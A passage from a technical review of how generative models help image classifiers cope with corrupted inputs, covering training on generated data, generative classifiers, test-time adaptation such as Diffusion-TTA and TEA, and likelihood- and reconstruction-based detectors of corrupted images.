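| Average corrupted accuracy | 53.0% | 14.4% |
| Corrupted as a share of clean | 66.1% | 33.5% |

The network trained on generated images was much less accurate on clean photographs than the one trained on real images, and it also kept a much smaller share of its accuracy under corruption. The difference was largest for the five ImageNet-C corruptions, where the network trained on generated images kept an average of 15% of its clean accuracy and the one trained on real images kept 60%. For the depth-based corruptions, the shares were 52% and 72%. Under shot noise, the network trained on generated images was 5.1% accurate.

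Singh and colleagues suggest that real photo collections already contain some noise, blur and compression, which generated pictures currently lack. This is plausible, but the two networks were also trained differently. A clean accuracy of 80.1% is high for a ResNet-50 and suggests a modern training recipe, which could explain part of the difference.

A comparison of CLIP models supports the main finding better, because it varies the source of the images while keeping their number fixed. The table gives the share of clean accuracy that each model keeps under corruption:

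| Training images | All real | All generated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 44% | 29% | 46% |
| 128 million | 46% | 28% | 48% |
| 256 million | 51% | 31% | 52% |
| 371 million | 52% | 31% | 52% |

Replacing all the real training images with generated ones lowers accuracy by 15 to 21 points, but replacing only some of them does not lower it and may raise it slightly. Generating more images does not close the gap, since accuracy with purely generated data rises by only 2 points when the training set grows from 64 to 371 million images.

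The content of the generated images matters more than their number. Singh and colleagues compared vision transformers trained on 16 million images generated from different prompts. The network kept 42% of its clean accuracy under corruption when the prompts were bare class names, and 54% when they combined the class name with one of 80 phrases commonly used with CLIP, such as "high-quality photo of". Greater variety is the obvious explanation, but some of these images may also have contained mild corruption, because CLIP's standard phrases include "a blurry photo of" and "a pixelated photo of".

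Later results from Siedel and colleagues suggest that suitably altered generated images can make up for the lack of real ones. On TinyImageNet, they trained a classifier only on stylized generated images. It was almost as accurate on clean images as their baseline, which was trained on real images, and more accurate on corrupted ones. However, the real images were not stylized, so the comparison does not show that generated images are as good as real ones when both are stylized.

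A smaller experiment shows that the search for the best ratio can be unreliable. Seth, Bhandari and Lakara (2023), in *Analyzing Effects of Fake Training Data on the Performance of Deep Learning*, trained digit classifiers on mixtures of real images and images from a generative adversarial network, then tested them on digits with shot noise. Accuracy was 91.6% with real images only and 76.6% with generated images only. It peaked at 96.0% with seven real images to each generated one, but fell to 76.3% at ten to one. The paper gives only one result per ratio. A mixture with so few generated images should give about the same accuracy as real images alone, so differences between training runs probably explain much of this pattern.

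### Adversarial training and why its gains may not carry over

Generated data have helped far more against adversarial attacks. Adversarial training attacks every training image and teaches the classifier to label the attacked version correctly:

L = average over images of max over δ of loss( f(x + δ), y )

Here δ may change each pixel value by at most a fixed amount, usually 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues added generated images to the classifier's training data. The images came from a diffusion model trained on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs as the classifier, and an ordinary classifier labelled them. With 100 million generated images and longer training, accuracy under attack rose from 57.1% to 66.1%. On ImageNet it rose by only 0.9 points, to 45.3%.

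Gowal and colleagues found that even extremely blurry generated images helped a little. They fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to the pixel values of each class and drew samples from it. Accuracy under attack rose by 0.9 points when these samples made up a fifth of each batch. The paper's theory explains how such poor images can help. If the classifier has unlimited capacity, the generator need not match the real distribution, as long as the labels are right, the samples are not themselves adversarial, and every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing. A classifier with limited capacity benefits more from a generator that matches the real distribution.

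Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, found that generated images could even replace the real ones. A ResNet-18 trained only on a million images from a diffusion model reached 53.1% under attack, against 48.7% for one trained on the 50,000 real images. They also proved a bound. Let R be the average distance from an image to the nearest one that the classifier gets wrong. Then

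| R(generated) − R(real) | ≤ W

where W is the least average change that would turn the generated images of each class into the real ones. A classifier that withstands attacks on generated images will therefore withstand them on real images too, if the generator is good enough.

Image quality scores are a poor guide to whether a generator is good enough for training the classifier. The usual score, FID, compares the means and covariances of a pretrained network's features on real and generated images, and lower is better. Sehwag and colleagues found that images from StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network, had a better FID than those from the diffusion model, but training on them gave a robust accuracy of only 45.0%. Siedel and colleagues found that stylizing half of the generated CIFAR-100 images worsened FID from 3.3 to 13.1, yet accuracy on corrupted images was highest at about that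 share.

Later work has extended the gains to ImageNet. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, added 4 million generated images and raised ConvNeXt-B's accuracy under attack from 49.4% to 54.3%. Training the classifier's internal features to resemble those of the diffusion model raised it to 56.4%, again without adding computation at test time. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under attack now exceeds 70%, with 50 million generated images.

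These gains may not carry over to corruption, because adversarial training needs a great deal of data and overfits badly. Huang and colleagues describe how accuracy under attack can fall on test images while the training loss is still improving. New images directly counteract this overfitting, but ordinary training overfits less and so may benefit less from them.

Adversarial training also applies attacks to the generated images, so each one becomes an example of the problem the classifier will face. Clean generated images do not train the classifier on fog or blur. Training it on these in the same way would require a corruption model that adds the corruptions expected in use to the generated images.

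The changes also differ in size. Fog can shift a whole region by 60 brightness levels, compared with 8 in the attacks, so a bound on the distance to the nearest error is of little use. Adversarial training also reduces clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, trained with generated data, labelled 74.4% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 83.9% for the ordinary ConvNeXt-B that Gao and colleagues tested.

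### Synthetic-domain alignment

Training on generated images can also prepare a classifier for restored inputs. A picture restored by a diffusion model is partly generated, so a classifier trained on photographs may misclassify it even if the object is clear. In experiments by Seth and colleagues, a classifier trained on real digits scored 94.8% on real test digits but only 23.7% on generated ones. On CIFAR-10, with a better generator, the scores were 67.7% and 63.4%.

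*Everything to the Synthetic* (2024) proposes synthetic-domain alignment, which moves both the classifier and the test inputs to the same kind of image:

1. Train the classifier on real photographs as usual.
2. Generate labelled images, add noise to them and denoise them with the diffusion model that will later restore the test inputs. Fine-tune the classifier on the results.
3. In use, restore each input with that diffusion model and give it to the fine-tuned classifier.

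The second step needs none of the original photographs, so it can be used when a company has released a classifier but not its training data. Passing the generated images through the restoring model matters because two diffusion models can leave different traces in the images they produce. The approach is also consistent with the theory that retrained classifiers depend less on realistic restorations.

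DiffAUD adapts its classifiers similarly, but trains them on real photographs that have been corrupted and then restored, so they can learn what damage remains after restoration. Synthetic-domain alignment starts from clean generated images, so the classifier learns the traces of the diffusion model but not those of the corruption. This alignment should help most with noise, which DDA removes well, and least with fog, which DDA leaves in the picture. Unlike the other methods in this section, it also requires running the full restoration on every test input.

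## Using the generative model to classify or to correct the classifier

A generative model can also replace the classifier. An ordinary classifier is discriminative, which means that it learns p(y | x) directly from labelled examples. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and finds the label with Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / Σ_k p(x | k) · p(k)

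The denominator is the same for every class, so if all classes are equally common, the classifier picks the one with the highest p(x | y). The idea goes back at least to Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936, as Li, Kumar and Pathak point out in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025).

For a corrupted input, Bayes' rule needs p(x̃ | y), which depends on the corruption model as well:

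p(x̃ | y) = ∫ κ(x̃ | x) · p(x | y) dx

In the two-feature example, a generative classifier that fits a bell curve to each feature in each class has the same weights as the clean classifier, so its accuracy on corrupted inputs is also 72.6%. If the noise is known, correcting one variance raises the accuracy to 86.7% without retraining. For photographs, the integral is usually too hard to compute, so researchers score the corrupted image as if it were clean. Bayes' rule does not guarantee that this works better than an ordinary classifier.

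### The diffusion classifier step by step

A diffusion model can classify if its network takes a class label as an extra input. It cannot compute p(x | y) exactly, but its error in predicting noise gives an approximation. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) uses this procedure:

1. Draw a step t and Gaussian noise ε, and add the noise to the input to get x_t.
2. For each class y, predict the noise with y as the label.
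3. Record the squared error for each class.
4. Repeat with other values of t and ε, and average the errors.
5. Choose the class with the smallest average error.

As a formula,

ŷ = the y with the lowest average over t and ε of ‖ ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y) ‖²

The correct label gives information about the input under the noise, so the prediction should be slightly better with it than with a wrong label. For similar classes, the difference in error can be very small. Suppose the errors for "wolf" and "husky" differ by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across draws. With 25 draws, the standard error of the difference is 0.002, which is too large to separate the two classes. With 250 draws, it is about 0.0006.

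With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 250 draws per class would take 250,000 runs of the network for a single picture. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, describe the usual shortcut of using 25 draws for every class and then 250 for the five classes with the lowest errors, which takes about 26,000 runs. Even on a test with only 100 classes, they found that the method needed about 100,000 times as much computation per picture as ResNet-50.

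Other work reduces the computation in different ways. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses an algorithm named Sift-and-Refine, and *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) redesigns the network. Its method first changes the input to make it more probable under the model, then classifies it with Bayes' rule. It reached 75.7% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, 4.8 points more than the best adversarial training at the time. Both papers study attacks, so they give little evidence about corruption.

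### Why modelling the whole input might help

Suppose nearly all training pictures of waterbirds show water in the background. A discriminative classifier can label most of them correctly from the water alone. Its loss on these pictures is then close to zero, so training does little to make it learn the shape of the bird. A generative classifier has to model the whole picture, including the bird.

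Li and colleagues found some direct support for this account in CivilComments, a collection of online comments that the classifier sorts into toxic and harmless. For the discriminative model, the gradient from typical comments soon shrank to almost nothing, so these comments no longer affected training. For the generative model, it stayed about the same size. The researchers also compared accuracy on five benchmarks, in most cases on the group of test examples with the worst results:

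| Benchmark | What differs from most training data | Ordinary training | Best other discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background does not match the bird | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | Unusual pairing of gender and hair colour | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from a new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | Satellite images from another period | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
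| CivilComments | Comments about particular groups of people | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The discriminative networks were ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers for images and a transformer for text. The other discriminative methods give extra weight to difficult or rare examples. The generative classifiers were diffusion models for images and an autoregressive model for text. Li and colleagues trained all the models from scratch, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how pretrained classifiers would do.

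The generative classifier was best on all five datasets, though its lead ranged from 0.5 to 46.5 points. On CivilComments it was much less accurate on ordinary test data, at 79.8% against 90.6%. Model size probably does not explain the results. The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 had 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. Among text models with the same architecture, the generative one was still more accurate on the worst group, at 61.4% against 35.7%.

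None of these five shifts is a corruption, and the explanation does not easily extend to corruptions. Li and colleagues also ran a simplified test with one reliable feature, one misleading feature and many features of pure noise. A generative classifier gave the misleading feature almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, whereas a discriminative one needed thousands. When they raised the standard deviation of the reliable feature from 0.15 to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than the discriminative one.

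Generative classifiers therefore seem to favour the features that agree most consistently with the label in the training data, but corruption damages features that were reliable in training. For example, if fur texture is the most consistent sign of a cat in clean photographs, a generative classifier may well rely on it too.

### Results on sketches and other unusual pictures

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* reports an encouraging early result on ImageNet-A, where the diffusion classifier's accuracy was 15 to 25 points higher than its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet would predict. However, ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so a very different kind of classifier may have an advantage there. The paper reports no such benefit on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, another collection of photographs of everyday objects.

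In 2023, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos compared generative classifiers with people and, according to Chen, Inouye and Gao, found that the classifiers rely on shape much as people do and tend to make mistakes on the same images. Li and colleagues add that such models were more robust to synthetic corruptions, but warn that the cause could be their extra pretraining data or something specific to diffusion.

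Chen, Inouye and Gao tested whether a different kind of generative classifier has the same strengths. Their visual autoregressive model (VAR) encodes a picture as a series of grids from coarse to fine and predicts each grid from the coarser ones. It can compute p(x | y) in one run per class. The coarse grids are enough to rule out most classes, so the full method needs 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier. The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes and on shifted versions of about the same size. ViT-B/16 is a discriminative transformer, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, toys and other depictions of objects.

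| Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 83.4% | 44.0% | 45.5% | 34.7% | 2.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.2% | 86.9% | 52.5% | 52.0% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Diffusion | 90.3% | 80.6% | 38.3% | 53.7% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| VAR | 89.3% | 79.3% | 33.1% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 10.0% |

VAR does better than ResNet-50 only on ImageNet-A. The diffusion classifier is clearly better than ResNet-50 on sketches as well, but its 1.7-point lead over ViT-B/16 there could be due to chance, since each shifted set has about 1,000 pictures.

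Chen, Inouye and Gao conclude that diffusion probably does well on sketches because it is trained to remove noise, not because its objective is generative. This is plausible, since VAR also has a generative objective but is trained without noise, and it does worse on sketches. Part of VAR's weakness comes from fine-tuning that strengthened the influence of the class label, but even a version without this step scored only 40.4% on sketches. However, the models also differ in size and design, and another classifier in the study does not fit the explanation well. It uses MeanFlow, a close relative of diffusion that also learns from noised pictures, but it scored only 3.9% on sketches. It may simply have been a poor classifier, since its accuracy on ordinary pictures was only 50.3%.

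### Results on corruptions

Direct tests on corruptions are less encouraging. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and Song, 2021) tested close relatives of diffusion models as classifiers on CIFAR-10. They were the most accurate generative classifiers at the time on clean images, but under common corruptions they were at most slightly more robust than discriminative networks. Like diffusion models, they learn by removing noise, so such training does not seem to be enough to make a classifier robust to corruption.

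*Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier* (2020) reports accuracy gains of around 20% on CIFAR-10-C from refusing to classify doubtful inputs. The share of refused inputs grows as the corruption becomes more severe, so the gains do not show that the classifier recognises corrupted images better.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Chen, Inouye and Gao tested on ImageNet-C, perhaps partly because of the computation required. At 26,000 runs of a large network per image, the 750,000 images at severity 5 would take about 20 billion runs. The evidence for replacing a classifier with a generative one to handle corruption therefore comes mostly from results on other kinds of shift.

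### Diffusion-TTA

The same idea takes less computation if we keep the discriminative classifier and use a generative model to correct it. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet et al., 2020) describes an early example, a network that generates features from its own prediction, compares them with the features of the input and revises the prediction, though it was tested mainly on adversarially attacked pictures of clothing. Later methods adapt ordinary pretrained classifiers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen et al., 2026) lists low entropy, consistent predictions and good reconstruction among the usual objectives of test-time adaptation, and a generative model is one way to pursue good reconstruction.

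Prabhudesai, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-TTA*, use a diffusion model that takes the embedding of a class label as an extra input. For each test image x̃, the method repeats these steps:

1. Run the classifier, which gives a probability p_j for each class j.
2. Mix the embeddings ℓ_j of all classes in these proportions, which gives c = Σ_j p_j · ℓ_j.
3. Add noise to x̃ at many randomly chosen levels and predict the noise with c as the label.
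4. Calculate the average error L = ‖ ε − ε_φ(x_t, c, t) ‖².
5. Change the classifier's weights slightly in the direction that lowers L.

The final answer is the adapted classifier's prediction. If the classifier gives "wolf" 60% and "husky" 40%, and more "husky" in the mixture would improve the noise prediction, step 5 raises the probability of "husky". One mixture covers all the classes, so the method does not need a separate run for each of the 1,000 labels. For ImageNet classifiers, Prabhudesai and colleagues also update the diffusion model.

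The average in step 4 needs many noise samples. On ImageNet-A, adapting with one sample at a time lowered ConvNeXt-T's accuracy from 22.7% to 19.8%, because the correct label does not have the lowest error at every noise level. With about 180 samples, accuracy rose to 24.7%, and updating the diffusion model as well raised it to 25.8%.

The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C before and after adaptation. The weights carry over from one image to the next, so the classifier keeps adapting as more images arrive.

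| Network | Gaussian noise | Fog | Pixelation | Snow | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.3% → 19.0% | 25.2% → 43.2% | 26.5% → 50.2% | 16.7% → 33.6% | 3.6% → 2.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 16.4% → 47.4% | 32.3% → 65.9% | 37.2% → 69.0% | 38.3% → 62.6% | 32.0% → 46.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 33.0% → 54.9% | 34.4% → 67.7% | 49.3% → 71.7% | 44.5% → 64.8% | 39.8% → 55.7% |

These gains are much larger than DDA's, and they include a gain on fog, where DDA brought no improvement. Diffusion-TTA only has to find the label that best explains the foggy picture, without removing the fog, and it can learn from many foggy pictures in a row.

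That last advantage seems to matter most. When Prabhudesai and colleagues reset the weights after every image, ConvNeXt-T's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 16.4% to only 21.0%, compared with 47.4% without resetting. DDA treats each image separately, so comparing it with the 47.4% figure is unfair. Adapting the weights might help much less than the table suggests if a camera's conditions change from picture to picture.

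Some of the improvement is also unrelated to corruption. With resetting, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures rose from 69.5% to 77.2%, probably because the diffusion model has learned a good deal about the classes that the small network has not. The table covers only five corruptions. Adaptation takes about 55 seconds per image on an A100 GPU, four times as long as DDA took on an older GPU. For ResNet-50, Tent, which updates a classifier to lower the entropy of its predictions and needs much less computation, did equally well on fog and better on contrast.

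### Energy-based adaptation

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TEA*, need no separate generative model, because they use the energy E(x) = −ln Σ_y exp( f_y(x) ) that an ordinary classifier already defines. If Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one,

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z

The aim is to make the corrupted test images more probable under this model, so that it fits the data that actually arrive. Z depends on the weights, but its gradient is easy to estimate from images that the model generates. In each round, the method:

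1. Starts from a random image u and repeatedly moves it towards lower energy, with some fresh noise z each time: u ← u − (a/2) · ∇E(u) + a · z.
2. Calculates E(x̃) − E(u), the energy of the test images minus that of the generated ones.
3. Changes the weights of the normalization layers, about 1% of all the weights, to lower this difference.

The generated images prevent a useless solution. Adding 5 to every output of the classifier would lower the energy of every image by 5 without changing any prediction. The method gains nothing from this because it subtracts the energy of the generated images, which also falls by 5.

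Yuan and colleagues tested a wide residual network at severity 5. The third column gives the results of recomputing only the batch normalization mean μ and standard deviation σ from the test images.

| Test set | No adaptation | New μ and σ only | TEA | Clean accuracy, before and after TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 56.5% | 79.6% | 83.3% | 94.8% → 94.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 35.4% | 60.1% | 65.1% | 81.8% → 80.9% |
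| TinyImageNet-C | 21.2% | 27.7% | 31.7% | 63.2% → 51.7% |

The new μ and σ alone account for 86% of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C, 83% on CIFAR-100-C and 62% on TinyImageNet-C. The energy seems to add only 4 to 5 points. A second experiment supports this estimate. On a ResNet-50 whose normalization does not depend on stored μ and σ, TEA raised accuracy over all severities by 4.3, 4.7 and 3.8 points on the three test sets. Tent, a simpler update, reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10-C, about 2 points below TEA.

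The large loss on clean TinyImageNet pictures also comes from the normalization step, which by itself lowers accuracy to 45.0%. On CIFAR-10, TEA also brought the classifier's confidence closer to its accuracy, whereas Tent made the classifier more overconfident. All these tests used small images, so the benefit on full-sized photographs is unknown.

### Corrupted text in language models

A language model is a generative model of text that predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Language models sometimes answer a damaged prompt as if it were intact. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) looked for where in the network this recovery happens.

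Two small transformers, with 4 and 10 layers, were trained only on intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They were then tested on predicting the next number in new sequences, with 10 to 90% of the numbers blanked out or replaced. The 10-layer model remained at least 50% accurate with up to 40% of the numbers corrupted.

Garg and Beck used activation patching to find where the repair happens. They ran the model on the corrupted sequence, replaced its internal values at one position with those from a run on the clean sequence, and measured how much the score of the correct answer changed. In the first layer, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as patching an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching intact positions had more effect, and in the last layers almost all of the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. The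 damage therefore matters most in the early layers, after which the information needed for the answer gathers at intact positions.

Switching off all eight attention heads in any one layer hardly changed average accuracy, so the repair does not seem to depend on a single component. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same shift from corrupted to intact positions, though the depth at which it happened varied with the task. Patching measures where clean information would still change the answer, so it gives weaker evidence about how the network makes the repair.

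After Garg and Beck fine-tuned the 10-layer model on sequences with half of the numbers corrupted, its accuracy fell to 50% at 90% corruption instead of at 40%. Its accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed, from 99.9% to 99.7%. Training with 90% corruption gave worse results and lowered clean accuracy to 60.0%.

Number sequences are an unusually easy case because they are so redundant. If the step is constant, two intact numbers at known positions determine all the others, so even heavy corruption may destroy little of the information needed. Ordinary text is less redundant. Garg and Beck fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model, on damaged prompts. The model improved most on factual questions about a passage and less on multiple-choice questions, and no single level of training corruption was best for every task.

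Garg and Beck also predicted some of the failures before the model produced an answer. They trained a simple linear classifier on the values in the first layer of each pretrained model. The 10% of prompts it rated most risky contained 16 to 33% of all failures, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice.

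## Detecting corrupted inputs

A detector gives each input a score s, with higher values for more suspicious inputs, and flags the input if s exceeds a threshold. The system can then restore the flagged input, refuse to classify it or refer it to a person. A generative model can provide the score without examples of corruption, so in principle the detector can catch corruptions that nobody anticipated.

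Developers set the threshold using clean inputs held out from the generative model's training data. If they can accept false alarms on 5% of clean inputs, they choose the score that 5% of the held-out inputs exceed. Using training inputs would set the threshold too low, because the model fits them better than new inputs. Even with 1,000 held-out inputs, the 5% false-alarm rate has a margin of error of about ±1.4 percentage points.

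Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold:

true positive rate = flagged corrupted inputs / all corrupted inputs

false positive rate = flagged clean inputs / all clean inputs

Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC, the area under the curve of one rate against the other, covers all thresholds at once. It equals the probability that a random corrupted input scores higher than a random clean one:

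AUROC = P( s(x̃) > s(x) )

An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance. Below 50%, the score tends to rate corrupted inputs as more normal than clean ones.

### Why low likelihood fails

The obvious score is −log p(x̃), which is high when the model assigns the input a low probability. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known objection, by Nalisnick and colleagues, that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 itself. Ding and colleagues found the same reversal with a diffusion model.

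A simple model of images shows how this can happen. Suppose the 3,072 colour values of a clean 32 × 32 image were independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

log p(x) = −½ ‖x‖² + constant

The squared norm ‖x‖² averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 3,072), or about 78. Halving the contrast of a typical image divides its squared norm by four, to 768. This raises log p(x) by (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152 nats (the unit of natural logarithms). But 768 is about 29 standard deviations below the average, so practically no clean image has a squared norm that low.

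The most probable single image in this model is uniform grey. The region near it has very little volume in 3,072 dimensions, so almost all clean images lie in a thin shell some distance away, called the typical set. Noise moves an image outwards from the shell. Adding noise of standard deviation 0.5 raises the squared norm to 3,840 on average and lowers log p(x) by 384 nats. A likelihood score can therefore detect noise, but it rates low-contrast images above those of normal contrast because they are closer to uniform grey.

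Real images consist of coarse and fine patterns with very different variances. If pattern i has strength a_i and variance v_i, the Gaussian model becomes

log p(x) = −½ Σ_i a_i² / v_i + constant

Each pattern lowers the log-density by half a nat on average, however faint it is. Blur that erases the finest half of the patterns therefore raises the log-density by 1,536 × ½ = 768 nats. Noise of variance τ² lowers it by τ²/(2v_i) for each pattern, which is large for fine patterns because their variance v_i is small. Fog reduces contrast and adds a smooth pattern that lowers the log-density only slightly, because coarse patterns vary a great deal. A likelihood score should therefore detect noise easily but tend to miss blur, fog and low contrast.

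In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024), Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on clean CIFAR-10 images. When its likelihood was used to detect images corrupted at severity 5, the AUROC was 100% for Gaussian noise, 22.1% for fog, 5.2% for Gaussian blur and 2.2% for contrast.

Later explanations support the same conclusion. Serrà and colleagues proposed in 2020 that simple images get high likelihoods because they are easy to predict, and blur and low contrast make an image simpler. Others attribute the high likelihoods to the influence of backgrounds, or to the tendency of flows to learn relations between neighbouring pixels instead of the picture's content.

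### Typicality and likelihood ratios

A typicality test flags likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low:

s(x) = | log p(x) − μ |

where μ is the average log-likelihood of clean images. In the Gaussian example this would separate normal from halved contrast almost perfectly. Real photographs are harder because their likelihoods differ so much, for instance between a plain sky and dense leaves. If log p(x) had a standard deviation of 1,000 nats among clean images, instead of the example's 39, a shift of 1,152 nats would hardly stand out.

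Viviers and colleagues use "typicality" for a different score, the length of the gradient ‖∇ log p(x)‖. With Glow it misses noise and catches blur and low contrast, the reverse of the likelihood. They therefore combine the two and count deviations in either direction:

s(x) = | log p(x) − μ_L | / σ_L + | ‖∇ log p(x)‖ − μ_T | / σ_T

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each quantity on clean images. They also built a new flow, CovariateFlow, which splits an image into a slightly blurred copy and the remaining fine detail, then models the probability of the detail given the copy. It has fewer than a million parameters.

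The next table gives their AUROC values on CIFAR-10-C. The first three columns are for severity 5, and the last is the average over 19 corruptions and all five severities. The reconstruction scores come from a diffusion model.

| Score | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Contrast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 100% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 57.7% |
| Glow, gradient length | 0.5% | 85.5% | 91.2% | 41.6% |
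| Glow, combined | 100% | 82.0% | 91.0% | 69.3% |
| CovariateFlow, combined | 99.8% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 74.9% |
| Reconstruction from step 20 | 99.6% | 95.1% | 45.0% | 67.5% |
| Reconstruction from step 150 | 73.5% | 98.8% | 50.2% | 63.1% |

The combined score is clearly better than either part alone, but it is weak on mild blur and contrast changes. At severity 1, CovariateFlow's AUROC is 99.5% for noise, 50.1% for blur and 55.3% for contrast. On ImageNet200-C, which applies the 15 standard corruptions to 64 × 64 images, CovariateFlow averages 72.3%, compared with 64.5% for Glow using the same combined score.

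Detectors with these averages still make many errors. With its threshold set to misclassify 5% of one kind of CIFAR-10 image (clean or corrupted), CovariateFlow misclassifies about 62% of the other kind on average. Viviers and colleagues also compared filter widths on the same corruptions they used for testing, so the results may be slightly optimistic.

A likelihood ratio corrects for simplicity by comparing two models. The second model, p₀, should capture general image statistics but not the particular content of the training set:

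s(x) = log p₀(x) − log p(x)

Ren and colleagues proposed such ratios in 2019. Serrà and colleagues use a similar correction but replace the second model with an ordinary compression program such as PNG. If the compressed file has L(x) bits, the score is −log₂ p(x) − L(x). Subtracting L(x) keeps a simple image from looking normal merely because it is easy to predict.

The correction creates a new weakness by making noisy images look normal. Noise makes the compressed file much larger, so the correction subtracts a large L(x). When Viviers and colleagues tested the correction with a variational autoencoder, the AUROC at severity 5 was 96.2% for contrast and almost 100% for pixelation, but only 10.3% for Gaussian noise. The average over all corruptions was 57.2%, about the same as for Glow's plain likelihood.

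### Reconstruction error

A diffusion model can score an input without using likelihood. Graham and colleagues introduced the usual method in 2023. It adds noise to the input at several levels, denoises each copy, and averages the differences between the results and the input. The model should reproduce a clean image well and change a corrupted one, so a higher score suggests corruption.

In Viviers and colleagues' tests, starting from step 20 worked best overall because most corruptions affect fine detail, which the model restores in the last few steps. Starting from step 150 was worse for noise but better for blur and fog, with an AUROC of 95.0% for fog at severity 5. A diffusion model can therefore help detect fog even though DDA does not remove it. Both starting steps failed on contrast and brightness.

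The Gaussian example suggests why low contrast is difficult. The best denoiser at noise level σ multiplies the noisy image by 1/(1 + σ²), so an image whose pixels have variance v has an average squared error per pixel of

error = ( v·σ⁴ + σ² ) / (1 + σ²)²

At σ = 1, the reconstruction error is 0.50 for an image with normal contrast (v = 1) and 0.31 for one with halved contrast (v = 0.25). The low-contrast image is easier to reproduce because its pixel values vary less.

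Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove a general version of this result. Let U be the average uncertainty that remains about an image after the best possible denoising by a model of its own kind. Then

error(unusual) − error(clean) = [ U(unusual) − U(clean) ] + mismatch

The mismatch is the extra error from using a denoiser trained on clean images, and it is never negative. Unusual images have the lower error when the bracket is negative and larger in magnitude than the mismatch. In the contrast example, the bracket is −0.30 and the mismatch is 0.11, which add up to the difference of −0.19.

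### EigenScore and DUO

The spread of the possible clean images may reveal more than the denoiser's error does. Suppose every clean pixel is −1 or +1, equally often, and an unusual pixel is 0. Under heavy noise, the denoiser cannot tell −1 from +1 and predicts about 0, so it reproduces the unusual pixel best. The spread still tends to be larger for the unusual pixel, because −1 and +1 are far apart and a noisy 0 leaves more doubt between them than a noisy −1 or +1 does.

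Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, measure this spread for whole images. It equals σ² times the rate at which the denoiser's output changes with its input, so one can estimate it without drawing samples:

1. Add noise of standard deviation σ to the input.
2. Move the noisy image a small distance c in a direction v, then the same distance the other way.
3. Denoise both versions and calculate λ = (σ²/2c) · ‖ D(x_σ + c·v) − D(x_σ − c·v) ‖, where D is the denoiser.
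4. Adjust the directions until they are the ones with the largest λ, and add up the first few values.
5. Repeat at several noise levels, express each sum in standard deviations from the clean average, and add the results.

The paper's proof does not establish its claim that the spread must be larger for unusual inputs. The proof shows that, on unusual images, a denoiser trained on clean images does worse than one trained on those unusual images. A detector instead compares one denoiser on two kinds of image, and *DUO*'s formula shows that either kind can have the larger spread. In the purely Gaussian example, the spread is the same for every input, so EigenScore could not detect unusual ones.

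DUO adds the reconstruction error to a measure of sensitivity inside the network. It moves the noisy image in 32 random directions, records how one intermediate layer responds, and adds up the three strongest patterns of response. To choose the layer, it tests which one best distinguishes clean images from rotated or flipped copies, so it needs no real examples of unusual inputs. The final score is

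s(x) = γ · z_R + (1 − γ) · z_J

where z_R is the reconstruction score and z_J the sensitivity score, both standardised on clean images, and γ is a weight that also comes from clean images alone.

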